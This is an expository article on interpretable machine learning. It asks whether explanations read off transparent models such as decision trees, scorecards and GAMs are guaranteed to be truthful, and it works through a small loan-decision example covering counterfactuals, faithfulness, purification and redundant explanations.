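# Endogenous and exogenous explanations: does an explanation extracted from a transparent model stay truthful to it?

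## What are endogenous and exogenous explanations?

An endogenous explanation of a machine-learning model comes directly from the model and is expressed in the same features that the model uses. An exogenous explanation comes from a second model that imitates the first, or from a translation of the first model's inputs into different terms. Sokol and Vogt (2023), two computer scientists at ETH Zurich, drew this distinction in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, a short position paper for a workshop on machine learning in healthcare. They also made the strong claim that endogenous explanations are guaranteed to be truthful. Whether that claim holds depends on what "truthful" means and what counts as coming directly from a model, neither of which is obvious.

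In this field, a model is a rule that takes in facts about a case, called features, and returns an answer, called a prediction. A training algorithm usually produces the rule from many past cases with known answers, and the model can then make predictions for new cases. Some predictions matter a good deal to the people they concern. Lipton (2018), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, gives the example of a loan applicant who wants to know why the loan was refused, either to make a better application next time or to contest a mistaken premise.

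### A loan model with two tests

Suppose that a lender uses a decision tree, a model that runs a series of yes-or-no tests. The tree first tests whether the applicant defaulted on a debt in the past year (D=1 if so, D=0 if not). If D=1, it refuses the loan. Otherwise it tests whether the applicant's debt comes to at least 40% of income (H=1 if so), and refuses if it does. Everybody else gets the loan, so the tree refuses exactly when D or H holds. A hundred applicants divide like this:

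| Default in the past year (D) | Debt at least 40% of income (H) | Applicants | Tests the tree runs | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 40 | D only | refuse |
| yes | no | 10 | D only | refuse |
| no | yes | 10 | D, then H | refuse |
| no | no | 40 | D, then H | approve |

One of the ten applicants with high debt and no default owes 42% of income, and would like an explanation.

Here that seems easy, because the tree is a transparent model: anyone can inspect its features, its thresholds and how it reaches a prediction. Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), in *Interpretability and Explainability*, describe other kinds, including ordered lists of if-then rules, scorecards with whole-number points, and generalized additive models, whose score is a sum of separate functions, each of one or a few features. The opposite is a black box. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine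 Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, applies the term both to models too complicated for any human to follow, as large neural networks tend to be, and to models that a company owns and keeps secret. Even a simple loan tree would be a black box to the applicant if the lender refused to show it. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, argue for treating opaqueness as a continuous spectrum instead of a yes-or-no label, since how much a person understands of a model varies with background knowledge.

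### Why "before" and "after" is the wrong place to cut

Researchers usually divide explanations into ante-hoc and post-hoc. A model has ante-hoc interpretability if people can understand it by design, without a second model to explain it. A post-hoc explanation is produced by a separate procedure after training. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2019), a checklist for describing explanation methods, calls an approach ante-hoc if the same model predicts and explains, and post-hoc if different models do. Much of the advice in the field depends on this distinction. Rudin argues that people should use inherently interpretable models for decisions about bail or medical treatment, because such models provide their own explanations, which are faithful to what the model computes. Explanations from a second model added later are not guaranteed to be faithful.

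Sokol and Vogt found the split unclear, and their best example is a large decision tree. A tree that runs 20 tests on every case can have 2²⁰ endpoints, about a million. Each test is as easy to read as the two in the loan tree, but no one can take in the whole tree. Lipton even says that a deep tree could be less transparent than a fairly compact neural network. *Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge* (2021) says that a small tree explains itself, but that the user has to turn to explanation methods as it grows. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) holds that even an interpretable model needs an additional component to extract the explanation.

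The rule that such a component extracts from the million-endpoint tree could count as ante-hoc, because the model is transparent by design, or as post-hoc, because a separate procedure produced the rule after training. Sokol and Vogt ask what an expert does with a transparent model. The expert looks at the structure and reasons about it after the fact, and a reliable algorithm could do the same work. It would be odd if an explanation's status depended on whether a person or a program traced the branch.

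Another difficulty is that some methods everyone calls post-hoc are truthful to the model. A counterfactual states a change to the input that would have changed the prediction. For an applicant with debt at 42% of income, one counterfactual is "With debt at 39% of income you would have got the loan." An algorithm can find it by trying out values, without using the tree's structure, and anyone can confirm that it is correct by running the tree on 39%. The same is true of individual conditional expectation, a curve that plots the model's response as one feature of a case varies. Sokol and Vogt note that both methods give only a partial view, but what they show is true to the model's behaviour.

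### The definitions, and the guarantee

They distinguish endogenous from exogenous explanations by the source of the information in an explanation, regardless of when it was produced or what produced it. Endogenous insights come directly from a (transparent) model and operate on the same features as the model. Exogenous insights rest on a separate explanatory model or use a different representation of the data. In their view, endogenous insights are "guaranteed to be truthful", even when a separate algorithm extracts them after training.

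The definition of "exogenous" contains an "or", so an explanation can be exogenous in either of two ways, or both. Each cell below gives something the lender might tell the applicant at 42%.

| | Same features as the model | Different features |
|---|---|---|
| **Same model** | *Endogenous.* A branch read off the tree: "No default in the past year, debt at least 40% of income, so refuse." | *Exogenous.* The same branch put into debt bands: "Refuse, because debt is heavy (over 35% of income)." |
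| **Different model** | *Exogenous.* A one-test tree trained on the loan tree's answers: "Refuse if debt is at least 40% of income, otherwise approve." | *Exogenous.* A scorecard trained on the loan tree's answers: "Heavy debt, 2 points; recent money trouble, 3 points; refuse from 2 points up." |

All four give the right prediction for this applicant, and any errors they make are on other applicants. For example, the debt bands would lead someone with no default and debt of 37% to expect a refusal, but the original tree would approve the loan. The one-test tree is a surrogate model, a simpler model trained to imitate another so that people can read it instead. It errs on the ten applicants who defaulted but have little debt, so its fidelity, the share of cases on which it matches the original, is 90 out of 100. An exogenous explanation can therefore be true of a given case, but it isn't guaranteed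 to be.

Explanations of image models usually fall in the bottom right cell. LIME, a widely used method, alters an image in many small ways, records the black box's outputs, and fits a small linear model to them. The linear model uses patches of the image as inputs, while the black box uses pixels. The patches are an interpretable representation, a translation of the black box's inputs into concepts that people understand. Sokol and Flach's fact sheets already had a separate entry for whether an explanation uses the original domain or a transformed one.

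Sokol and Vogt don't prove the guarantee. They infer that an explanation is truthful because its information comes from the model and is expressed in the model's own terms. But suppose a programmer makes a mistake, and the routine that reads branches off the loan tree prints "debt below 40%" where it should print "at least 40%". The routine worked on the transparent model and used the model's own features, yet its output is false. If this counts as extraction, the guarantee fails. If it doesn't, the guarantee is true by definition, and someone still has to establish that each routine performs extraction. Sokol and Vogt probably intend something like the narrower definition, since elsewhere they describe a "deterministic, trustworthy and reliable" algorithm and say that post-hoc insights can be as faithful as ante-hoc transparency under certain conditions.

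### Translucency

Provenance has a companion axis that Sokol and Vogt call lineage. They liken it to translucency, an older term for how much an explanation draws on a model's inner structure. According to *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, an explanation that uses a linear model's weights is highly translucent, while a method that only manipulates inputs and observes predictions has zero translucency. *Understanding the data*, a tutorial page on extracting rules from neural networks, lists translucency among the ways extraction algorithms differ and cites a 1995 survey by Andrews, Diederich and Tickle.

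An explanation's translucency is separate from whether it is endogenous, as the loan tree shows. A lender's analyst who opens the tree and reads the number 40 at the debt test is using a method with high translucency. A colleague who can't see inside the tree could enter a made-up applicant with no default and lower the debt from 42% one point at a time until the answer flips at 39%. This method has low translucency, and its result is less precise, since it shows only that the threshold is above 39% and no higher than 40%. But the explanation is as endogenous as the analyst's, because it uses the tree's own feature and no second model. Low translucency also has the advantage of portability, mentioned in the textbook chapter, because the colleague's method works on any model that accepts inputs.

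Sokol and Vogt use both axes to redefine the old labels. Ante-hoc interpretability, in the strict sense that suits high-stakes work, means endogenous information with high translucency. "Post-hoc" has been used for anything with low translucency or exogenous information, which is why it covers both harmless counterfactuals and doubtful surrogates. They put "transparent" in brackets in their definition, so it is not clear whether the guarantee also applies to probing a black box in its own features.

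### The same issues under other names

Few other writers use the two words this way. Sarkar (2024) calls the explanations that language models give of their own answers "exogenous", meaning that the explanation is separate from the output it explains. By that definition, even an explanation from the same model is exogenous, so the two senses should not be mixed.

Other researchers study the same questions under different names, though. *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) divides models into internally interpreted ones, which do not separate the predictive model from the explanation model, and externally interpreted ones, which do. This is nearly the same distinction, applied to models rather than to explanations. "Glass-box" is another name for a transparent model, and *Explainability Fact Sheets* applies it to explanations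 that use a model's internal parameters. The terms for truthfulness vary even more. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, settle on "faithfulness" and list in a footnote other terms for roughly the same thing, including fidelity, accountability, trustworthiness, descriptive accuracy and robustness. Evidence about endogenous explanations therefore has to come mostly from work that doesn't use the term.

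### Truthful about what?

Suppose the lender tells one of the forty applicants who both defaulted and have high debt that the tree refused them because their debt is at least 40% of their income. Is that explanation true?

The lender's sentence is true of the tree's outputs, since the tree refuses all fifty applicants with debt at that level and would refuse any other applicant like them. But it is false as a description of the computation, because for this applicant the tree stopped at the default test and never used the debt figure. Suppose a second tree ran the same tests in reverse order, debt first and default second. It would refuse the same sixty people and agree with the original on every possible applicant. The lender's sentence would correctly describe how the second tree handles this applicant, even though it misdescribes the original, and nobody could tell from predictions alone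 which tree the lender has.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, name the two senses. Behavioural faithfulness requires that the explanation and the model produce the same outputs. Explanatory faithfulness requires that the explanation match the model's internal mechanism step by step. They define explanatory faithfulness for neural networks, by comparing the intermediate values that the explanation implies at each layer with those the network computes. For a tree, the steps are the tests on the branch.

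The difference between these senses has mattered in practice. COMPAS is a proprietary model that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that the fitted model used race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model can reproduce the scores fairly well by using race even if COMPAS itself does not. She considers it entirely possible that COMPAS does not depend on race beyond those correlations. Even a close match between the fitted model's predictions and COMPAS's scores would not have settled the question, because the accusation was about how COMPAS computes them.

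Sokol and Vogt do not say which sense of truthfulness they guarantee. They call counterfactuals truthful to a model "with respect to its predictive behaviour", which is the outputs sense, and a counterfactual could hardly meet the stricter one. But Rudin's phrase, "what the model actually computes", belongs to the stricter sense, and a reader who hears that an explanation comes directly from a transparent model will probably expect it to be truthful in that sense.

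Both senses are separate from how convincing an explanation is, which Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility. To show how far plausibility can differ from faithfulness, they invent a system that highlights words in a text to explain its answers. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users soon do better at their task because they learn to distrust answers with silly-looking explanations, although the highlighting never reflects how the system decides. Jacovi and Goldberg would therefore keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness altogether. What to use instead is still unresolved. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, treats faithfulness as an open validation problem because researchers rely on indirect measures whose results can vary across tasks and models.

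An explanation can also be true to the model when the prediction is wrong. Suppose the applicant at 42% would have repaid in full. It would still be true that the tree rejected the applicant because of the debt test. Robnik-Šikonja (2018), in *Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction*, states that the correctness of an explanation is independent of the correctness of the prediction, but adds that in experiments more accurate models have tended to allow better explanations.

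### Soundness and completeness

An explanation can fail by including a falsehood or by leaving something out. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes these failures with two terms borrowed from logic. Soundness ("nothing but the truth") is the extent to which each part of an explanation is truthful about the underlying system. Completeness ("the whole truth") is the extent to which the explanation describes all of that system.

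Their experiment varied soundness and completeness separately. They built a music recommender that found artists through the 15 listeners most similar to the user, then chose songs with an ensemble of 100 decision trees. To lower soundness, they trained a single tree on the ensemble's answers and explained that tree instead. To lower it further, they used a tree with only one test. To lower completeness, they withheld information, for instance by showing only five of the 15 similar listeners. In Sokol and Vogt's terms, only the cuts to soundness made the explanation exogenous.

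For the loan tree, "the tree refuses anyone whose debt is at least 40% of income" is sound about outputs but incomplete, because it leaves out the rule about defaults. "The tree refuses those people and nobody else" is unsound, because the tree also refuses the ten applicants with a default and little debt. Whether an explanation is complete also depends on what it is meant to explain. The branch "no default, debt at least 40%, refuse" is a complete account of what the tree did with the applicant at 42%, but it leaves out what the tree does with people who have defaulted.

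The meaning of "completeness" also varies. In *Explainability Fact Sheets*, it is how well an explanation generalises beyond the case that prompted it. The checklist's treatment of soundness matters more for the guarantee. Sokol and Flach recommend measuring soundness for post-hoc explanations, but hold that it does not apply to ante-hoc ones, because the same algorithm produces both the prediction and the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg disagree. They argue that "inherently interpretable" is a claim like any other, and that explanations from such models should face the same tests as post-hoc ones. They cite attention mechanisms, components of language-processing networks that assign weights to words. Researchers had treated those weights as built-in explanations until later experiments cast doubt on them.

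A defender of the guarantee can fairly answer that a network with attention was never a transparent model, but the loan tree is transparent, and the problem remains for the forty applicants with both a default and high debt. For any of them, a program that searches the tree for the shortest condition sufficient for refusal could return "debt at least 40% of income", taken directly from the tree and stated in its own features. That condition does guarantee refusal, but an applicant who took it as an account of what the tree did would be wrong about the computation.

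## How is an explanation read off a transparent model?

The explanation is found in a different part of each type of model, such as the points in a scorecard or the branches in a decision tree. Most extraction methods are short enough to carry out by hand on a small model. The methods vary in translucency, as the last column shows.

| Method | What it needs | What it returns | Translucency |
|---|---|---|---|
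| Contributions of terms | the weights or points, and one case | one number per feature, adding up to the score | high |
| Shape function of a GAM | the function stored for one feature | a curve of score against that feature's values | high |
| Rule along a tree's path | the tree's tests, and one case | the conditions that led to the prediction | high |
| Counterfactual from leaves | the conditions for every leaf, and one case | a change to the case that alters the prediction | high |
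| Individual conditional expectation | a model that accepts inputs, and one case | the model's output at each value of one feature | low |

### Adding up points

Suppose a second lender uses a scorecard that adds 3 points for a default in the past year, 2 for debt of at least 40% of income, and 1 for less than a year in the current job. The lender refuses anyone with 3 points or more. The applicant with no default and debt at 42% of income also applies here, eight months into a new job.

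Extracting an explanation means listing the points that each feature gives this applicant and adding them up. The applicant gets 0 for default, 2 for debt and 1 for the job, a total of 3, so the lender refuses. A linear model with numerical features works the same way, except that each contribution is a weight times a value. With a weight of 0.05 per percentage point of debt, this applicant's debt would contribute 0.05 × 42 = 2.1. The list is true even in the strict sense, as an account of the computation, because the scorecard computes its score by adding these same numbers.

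Debt mattered twice as much as the job for the score, but not for the decision. Either of two changes alone would have secured the loan. With debt at 39% the applicant would have had 1 point, and with four more months in the job, 2 points.

A generalized additive model replaces the fixed points with curves. Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, write it as

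g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, such as the probability that a borrower repays, and β₀ is a constant. Each f is the shape function of one feature. The link function g converts the expected outcome to a scale on which the terms can be added. Liyanage and Thayasivam use the Explainable Boosting Machine, a GAM from Microsoft Research. Its training procedure repeatedly cycles through the features, fitting a shallow tree on one feature at a time to correct the current predictions. It does this on several subsamples of the data and averages the results.

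After training, a lookup table remains for each feature. Plotting a table gives the shape function, and looking up an applicant's values in the tables gives each feature's contribution to that applicant's prediction. The model makes its predictions by doing the same lookups and adding the contributions, which is why Liyanage and Thayasivam call such explanations "lossless". Many GAMs also have terms for pairs of features. Enouen and Liu (2025) point out in *INSTASHAP* that people can still inspect these as heat maps.

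The terms are in the same unit as the model's score, which is easy to overlook. If the score is in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of repayment), a contribution of +1 raises one applicant's probability of repayment from 50% to 73% and another's from 95% to 98%. In both cases, the contribution is exact for the score but not for the probability.

### Following a branch and comparing leaves

To read a rule off a tree, a reader follows a case from the first test to an endpoint, or leaf, and writes down each result. For our applicant, this gives the branch already seen, "no default, debt at least 40%, refuse." If a longer branch tests debt several times, the rule needs only the tightest limits. *Counterfactual Explanations for Oblique Decision Trees* (Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada, 2021) describes each leaf of a tree like this one as a box with a lower and an upper bound for every feature. Any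 case inside the box gets that leaf's prediction, although a long branch can include tests that made no difference to the prediction.

The boxes also make counterfactuals easy to find. The survey *On the computation of counterfactual explanations* (2019) sets out the procedure:

1. List the leaves that give the wanted prediction.
2. For each one, work out the smallest change to the case that would lead there.
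3. Return the smallest of these changes.

Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada show that this search is exact for any tree that sends each case to a single leaf. Within a box, the nearest acceptable value of a feature is its current value if that lies between the lower and upper bounds, and the nearer bound otherwise.

The loan tree has only one approving leaf, which requires no default and debt between 0 and 40%. The applicant has no default, so only debt has to change. Its new value is the median of the applicant's 42% and the leaf's bounds, 0 and 40%, which is 40%. But a debt of exactly 40% leads to a refusal. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada warn that the solution always lies on the boundary of a leaf, where a tiny perturbation can change the prediction, and they suggest shrinking every leaf's box by a small margin. A margin of one point gives 39%. The lender can truthfully tell the applicant "With debt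 below 40% you would have got the loan", but not "with debt at 40%".

Sokol and Vogt suggest a shortcut, which is to compose counterfactuals from adjacent leaves. The refusing leaf at 42% and the approving leaf split at the same debt test and share everything above it, so changing the debt is enough to get from one to the other. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) had already presented a system that compares leaves more generally, a voice assistant called Glass-Box that explains a credit tree. A user can ask why, ask for a reason that leaves out some feature, or propose a change and ask what would follow. The system measures the distance between two leaves by comparing the tests on their branches, and a feature that appears on only one branch adds nothing to the distance.

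That convention is risky on the loan tree. The leaf for people who defaulted has no debt test above it, so its distance to the approving leaf includes the default and ignores debt. This produces the counterfactual "Without the default you would have got the loan." It is true for the ten applicants who defaulted and have little debt, but false for the forty who defaulted and have high debt, because the tree would then have tested their debt and refused them anyway. Sokol and Flach describe explanations from Glass-Box as "always truthful" because the prediction and the explanation come from the same model. But comparing leaves does not ensure this, so each counterfactual must also be checked against the applicant's own values. The system may well do this, since their stated aim is to find the fewest changes to that person's data.

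Even an exact search depends on someone's decision about what counts as a small change. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada note that the weights given to different features determine which leaf is nearest. They also let the user rule out changes. In one example, a tree predicted that a 25-year-old earned less than $50,000 a year. The nearest counterfactual changed the person's race, native country and capital losses. With race, country and sex fixed, the search returned more education, marriage to someone in the armed forces, and 39 hours of work a week instead of 40. When the user also ruled out changes to education and family status, it returned a different job and small capital gains and losses. All three counterfactuals correctly describe changes that would alter the tree's prediction, but they are not much use as advice.

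### Varying one feature

Drawing an individual conditional expectation curve requires no access to the model's structure. In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) keep all of a case's features fixed except one, run the model with each value that feature takes in the data, and plot the outputs. For an applicant with no default, the loan tree's curve for debt stays at "approve" up to 40% and then jumps to "refuse". For an applicant with a default, it stays at "refuse" at every level of debt.

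Averaging the curves over many cases gives the older partial dependence plot, which can hide such differences. For the hundred applicants, the average refusal rate is 50% when debt is below 40% and 100% when it is 40% or higher, although no individual applicant has a 50% chance of refusal. In a simulation by Goldstein and colleagues, the outcome rose with a feature for half the cases and fell for the other half. The individual curves showed both slopes, but their average was nearly flat.

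If the model is additive and its outputs are on the scale on which the terms add, every case's curve for a feature has the same shape as the GAM's own shape function, and the curves differ only in height. Someone who cannot open the lookup tables can therefore recover them by probing the model, though only up to a constant and at the values tried.

The curves can also extend into regions where the model had no training data. Goldstein and colleagues trained a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, on data with no cases in which two features were both positive. The curves still rose in that region. They correctly showed the forest's outputs, but such curves can't establish anything else.

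### Why the statements are true, and when they stop being true

Each method produces true statements for a different reason. The points are the numbers the scorecard adds. The conditions on a branch are the tests the tree ran, and anyone who meets them reaches the same leaf. A counterfactual is a claim about one altered applicant, and running the model once on that applicant shows whether the claim is true.

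A run at 39% does not, however, confirm that the tree would approve the loan at every debt level below 40%, or that no smaller change would be enough. Those claims follow from the tree's structure, because the approving leaf's box covers all debt below 40% and no other leaf approves. Someone who can only probe the model could try a thousand values and still miss a refusal between two of them. High translucency can therefore justify much wider statements, although it doesn't make any single tested statement truer.

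The guarantee also holds only if the computation is exact. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada compared their exact search with Feature Tweaking, an earlier method whose inventors claimed that it was optimal for a single tree. Feature Tweaking handles only numbers, so they encoded categories such as occupation as numbers and rounded the results back afterwards. It then found a valid counterfactual in only 28% of cases on census data and 22% on credit data, while the exact search always found one. On a dataset where Feature Tweaking always found a valid counterfactual, its changes were still larger on average, at a distance of 0.36 against 0.13 for the exact search. Feature Tweaking worked directly on a transparent tree and used the tree's own features, but this did not prevent rounding from producing invalid counterfactuals. Running the tree on each proposed counterfactual would have exposed them.

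The words in the explanation must also mean what the model's features mean. If the lender excludes mortgages from "debt" and the applicant includes them, they will disagree about whether 39% has been reached. The explanation must also come from the version of the model that made the decision. If the lender retrains the tree and the threshold drops to 38%, a counterfactual from the old tree is wrong about the new one. The explanation must also account for rules outside the tree, since a separate minimum age could lead the lender to refuse someone whom the tree would approve.

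Finally, the claim must not go beyond what someone has checked. "With debt below 40% you would have got the loan" describes an applicant who is otherwise identical, whereas "Get your debt below 40% and you will get the loan" predicts what will happen if the applicant reduces the debt. The applicant might do so through a settlement that the lender records as a default, and the tree's other test would then lead to another refusal. Sokol and Flach make the general point that such counterfactuals may be actionable but are not causal, because they do not come from a causal model.

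### Claims settled by running the model

In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) study systems in which a language model chooses explanation methods, applies them to another model and writes up the results. They call a tool "inherently faithful" if running the model being explained determines whether the tool's central claim is true, and the tool reports the result of that run. Their examples include State Editing, which changes the input and returns the model's new decision, and a counterfactual search that accepts a candidate only after the model's decision has changed as required. The search can use guesswork, which may make it miss answers but can't make it return false ones. Feature attributions such as Shapley values don't qualify, because no single run determines whether a feature's number is right.

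This definition depends on how someone can test a claim, whereas Sokol and Vogt's depends on where the information came from. It clearly applies to black boxes, since Kim and colleagues explained neural networks that act in a simulated open world, but it is uncertain whether Sokol and Vogt's guarantee extends that far. The definition is narrower in another respect. It excludes "The tree tested for a default first and then for debt", a true endogenous explanation, because outputs can't confirm the order of the tests. Kim and colleagues state that their definition does not require a complete account of the model's internal mechanism.

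Their experiment gives some idea of how much the checks help. Their system splits a draft explanation into separate claims, tests the doubtful ones with up to three tool calls each, and removes or rewrites those that fail. To score an explanation, they had a language model use it to predict what the network would do in altered situations, then ran the network to see whether the predictions were correct. Across 41 scenarios, 46% were correct, compared with 17% without the checks and 18% when the system only reflected on its draft.

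Although testing claims helped a great deal and the tool results were true, more than half the predictions still failed. Kim and colleagues warn that the score is not the share of true statements, and that the language model making the predictions could introduce its own errors. But some of the shortfall probably comes from explanations that generalise beyond the few situations the system tested. They note that a valid counterfactual does not prove that there was only one cause or that a rule holds everywhere.

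### One model, several sets of numbers

Reading contributions off an additive model involves an easily missed choice of baseline. Suppose the second lender rewrites its scorecard so that everybody starts with 3 points, a clean record takes 3 off, and a default adds nothing. The other two features keep their points. Every applicant has the same total as before, but our applicant's list becomes start 3, clean record −3, debt 2, job 1. Both lists are exact, even though the clean record contributed nothing under the old scorecard and now takes off 3 points.

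The same thing can happen in any additive model, because adding a constant to one shape function and subtracting it from another leaves every prediction unchanged. The usual remedy is centring, which subtracts from each function its average over some set of cases and adds those averages to the model's constant. Of the hundred applicants, fifty have defaulted and fifty have high debt. If twenty are new in their jobs, the average points under the original scorecard are 1.5, 1 and 0.2, which makes the constant 2.7. Our applicant gets −1.5 for default, +1 for debt and +0.8 for the job, and the total is still 3. Each number is now the difference between the applicant's points and the average of the hundred. Differences within a feature don't change, so high debt adds 2 points more than low debt in all three versions.

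Terms for pairs of features cause a harder problem. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) show in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* that effects can move freely between main effects, which belong to single features, and interactions, which belong to combinations. For example, x + y + xy, which has two main effects and an interaction, equals (x + 1)(y + 1) − 1, which has only an interaction and a constant.

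The loan tree also has additive forms, with 1 for refuse and 0 for approve. One is D + H − DH. Another is a single table for the combination of D and H, with no main effects. Both give the same decision for every applicant, but the first suggests that a default matters by itself, while the second suggests that it doesn't.

Lengerich and colleagues propose to count as a pure interaction only the variation that no smaller set of features can account for. This is equivalent to a decomposition from statistics, the functional ANOVA, which requires every row and column of an interaction table to average zero. Their algorithm, purification, moves the averages out. Take the table for the loan tree, and give all four combinations equal weight:

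1. The row for a default contains 1 and 1, with an average of 1. The row for no default contains 0 (low debt) and 1 (high debt), with an average of 0.5. Subtract these averages from the rows and add them to the main effect of default. The rows become 0, 0 and −0.5, 0.5.
2. The low-debt column now contains 0 and −0.5, with an average of −0.25, and the high-debt column contains 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25. Subtract these too, and add them to the main effect of debt.
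3. The interaction is now +0.25 for applicants with exactly one of the two problems and −0.25 for everybody else, and all its rows and columns average zero. Centre the main effects, which gives ±0.25 for each feature and a constant of 0.75.

The algorithm needs only one pass when the weights are equal. Otherwise it repeats the first two steps, and Lengerich and colleagues prove that it converges quickly.

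The weights matter, however. If they match the actual applicants (40, 10, 10 and 40), the constant drops to 0.6 and the interaction becomes +0.4 for people with exactly one problem and −0.1 for the rest. Nor is this the only decomposition with a claim to be unique. Enouen and Liu define a functional ANOVA by conditional averages, so that the effect of having no default is the refusal rate among people without one (20%) minus the overall rate (60%), or −0.4. The two definitions agree when features are independent, but among these applicants default and high debt tend to go together. For the applicant at 42%, the possibilities so far are:

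| Version of the loan tree | Constant | Default | Debt | Combination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combination table only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D + H − DH | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Purified, equal weights | 0.75 | −0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | 1 |
| Purified, actual applicants | 0.6 | −0.25 | +0.25 | +0.4 | 1 |
| Conditional averages, actual applicants | 0.6 | −0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 | 1 |

A lender could pick any row and report it without misstating any prediction. On real data, the choice can produce strange readings. Lengerich and colleagues trained a model of Californian house prices whose unpurified term for latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. Purification removed this oddity. In a model of deaths in intensive care, the curve for one blood test changed with the weights they used. The curve for age hardly moved in models that fit main effects before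 interactions, so the problem is smaller for GAMs of that kind. They advise specifying the data distribution before interpreting any effect.

Purification usefully sets a convention, but it also changes the numbers that the model adds. If a lender computes scores with the original tables and reports the purified ones, its explanations describe the outputs correctly but misstate the steps. The lender can avoid this by using the purified tables as the model. The loan tree doesn't add numbers, so it doesn't have that option, and every row of the table above describes only its outputs. The last three rows also depend on weights that are not in the tree, and an applicant who is told "−0.25 for default" would need to know whose average that is measured against.

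## Can a true explanation say too much or too little?

For the applicant whose debt was 42% of income, the lender read this branch off the tree: "No default in the past year, debt at least 40% of income, so refuse." Both conditions are true and the tree tested both, but the explanation oddly lists a clean record as a reason for refusal when it made no difference to the outcome. With the same debt and a recent default, the lender would still have refused the applicant, one test sooner.

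### Conditions that make no difference

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, compare branches like this one with what they call abductive explanations. An abductive explanation is a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. Every feature in the set is necessary, because the guarantee fails without it. In symbols, suppose the model κ gives case v the prediction c. A set X of features guarantees that prediction if

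for every case x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for each feature i in X, then κ(x) = c

and X is an abductive explanation if no smaller set inside X does the same. A path through a tree is redundant if it tests features that such an explanation can do without.

The applicant at 42% has one abductive explanation, high debt. An approved applicant's explanation needs both features, since either problem would have led to a refusal. Someone with a default and high debt has two explanations, one for each problem. An abductive explanation contains no unnecessary features, but it isn't always the shortest, because a case can have one explanation with a single feature and another with two. Finding the shortest is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large tree.

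The definition also gives a test of relevance. A feature is relevant to a decision if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation or, equivalently, to at least one contrastive explanation. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that could alter the prediction if they changed while the rest stayed the same. For the applicant at 42%, a change in debt alone could reverse the refusal, so the default record is irrelevant by both tests. For someone with both problems, only a change in both could reverse it, so both are relevant.

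Relevance in this sense depends on outputs, so the relevant features can differ from the ones the tree used. The tree tested the default record of the applicant at 42%, although that record was irrelevant. For the forty people with both problems, debt was relevant, but the tree never tested it.

### Removing them

To find an abductive explanation for a path, Izza and colleagues go through its features one at a time:

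1. Free one feature, so that it can take any value.
2. Search the tree for a leaf with a different prediction that a case could now reach, with the other features still in the ranges that the path allows.
3. If there is such a leaf, put the feature back. Otherwise leave it free.
4. Go on to the next feature.

On the applicant's path, the default record can stay free, because both answers lead to a refusal when debt is high. Freeing debt as well would make the approving leaf reachable, so debt must stay fixed. The result is "debt at least 40%, so refuse." One pass is enough, since freeing more features can only make more leaves reachable, so a feature that was necessary earlier will still be necessary at the end.

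Each step takes at most one pass through the tree, so the running time is polynomial, growing no faster than the size of the tree times the number of features. In practice it is very short. With one commercial program, Interpretable AI, training a tree took 70 seconds on average and removing the redundancy took 0.06 seconds.

Two details of the method matter for truthfulness. It considers only features on the path, so for the forty people with a default and high debt it returns only the default, because the tree never tested their debt. That avoids the misleading answer from the first section, where a program searched for any sufficient condition. Izza and colleagues also prefer to state the range from the path, "at least 40%", instead of the applicant's own value. "Debt of exactly 42%" would also guarantee the refusal, but it would cover hardly anybody else.

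### How much redundancy there is

Redundancy can grow without limit, as a longer version of the loan tree shows. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with at least one of m problems. Whichever problem the tree tests first, a "yes" means refusal and a "no" leaves the same task with m − 1 problems. An applicant refused at the last test has passed m − 1 tests and failed one. The path has m conditions, but the abductive explanation contains only the failed test. With 20 problems, that applicant would read 19 passed tests before the one that caused the refusal. Changing the order of the tests changes who gets the long explanation but not how long it is. No training algorithm can avoid the long path, because every tree that computes this rule exactly has this shape.

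For some rules, a decision tree can have no redundant tests on any path. If the lender refused people with exactly one of two problems, for example, every path would need both tests. But Izza and colleagues prove that such trees can represent only a narrow class of functions, and they argue that these trees will be rare in practice.

Experiments that Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva first reported in *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) support this. They trained trees on 80 public datasets with two programs, Interpretable AI and the older ITI. On average, 32.1% of paths were redundant in the Interpretable AI trees and 46.9% in the ITI trees. On a lending dataset the shares were 73% and 69%, and the redundant paths covered 80% of the feature space in both trees. That 80% is a share of all possible combinations of feature values, however common each one is, so the share of borrowers who would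 get a redundant explanation could be different. In the loan tree, for example, the redundant path covers one of the four combinations but only ten of the hundred applicants.

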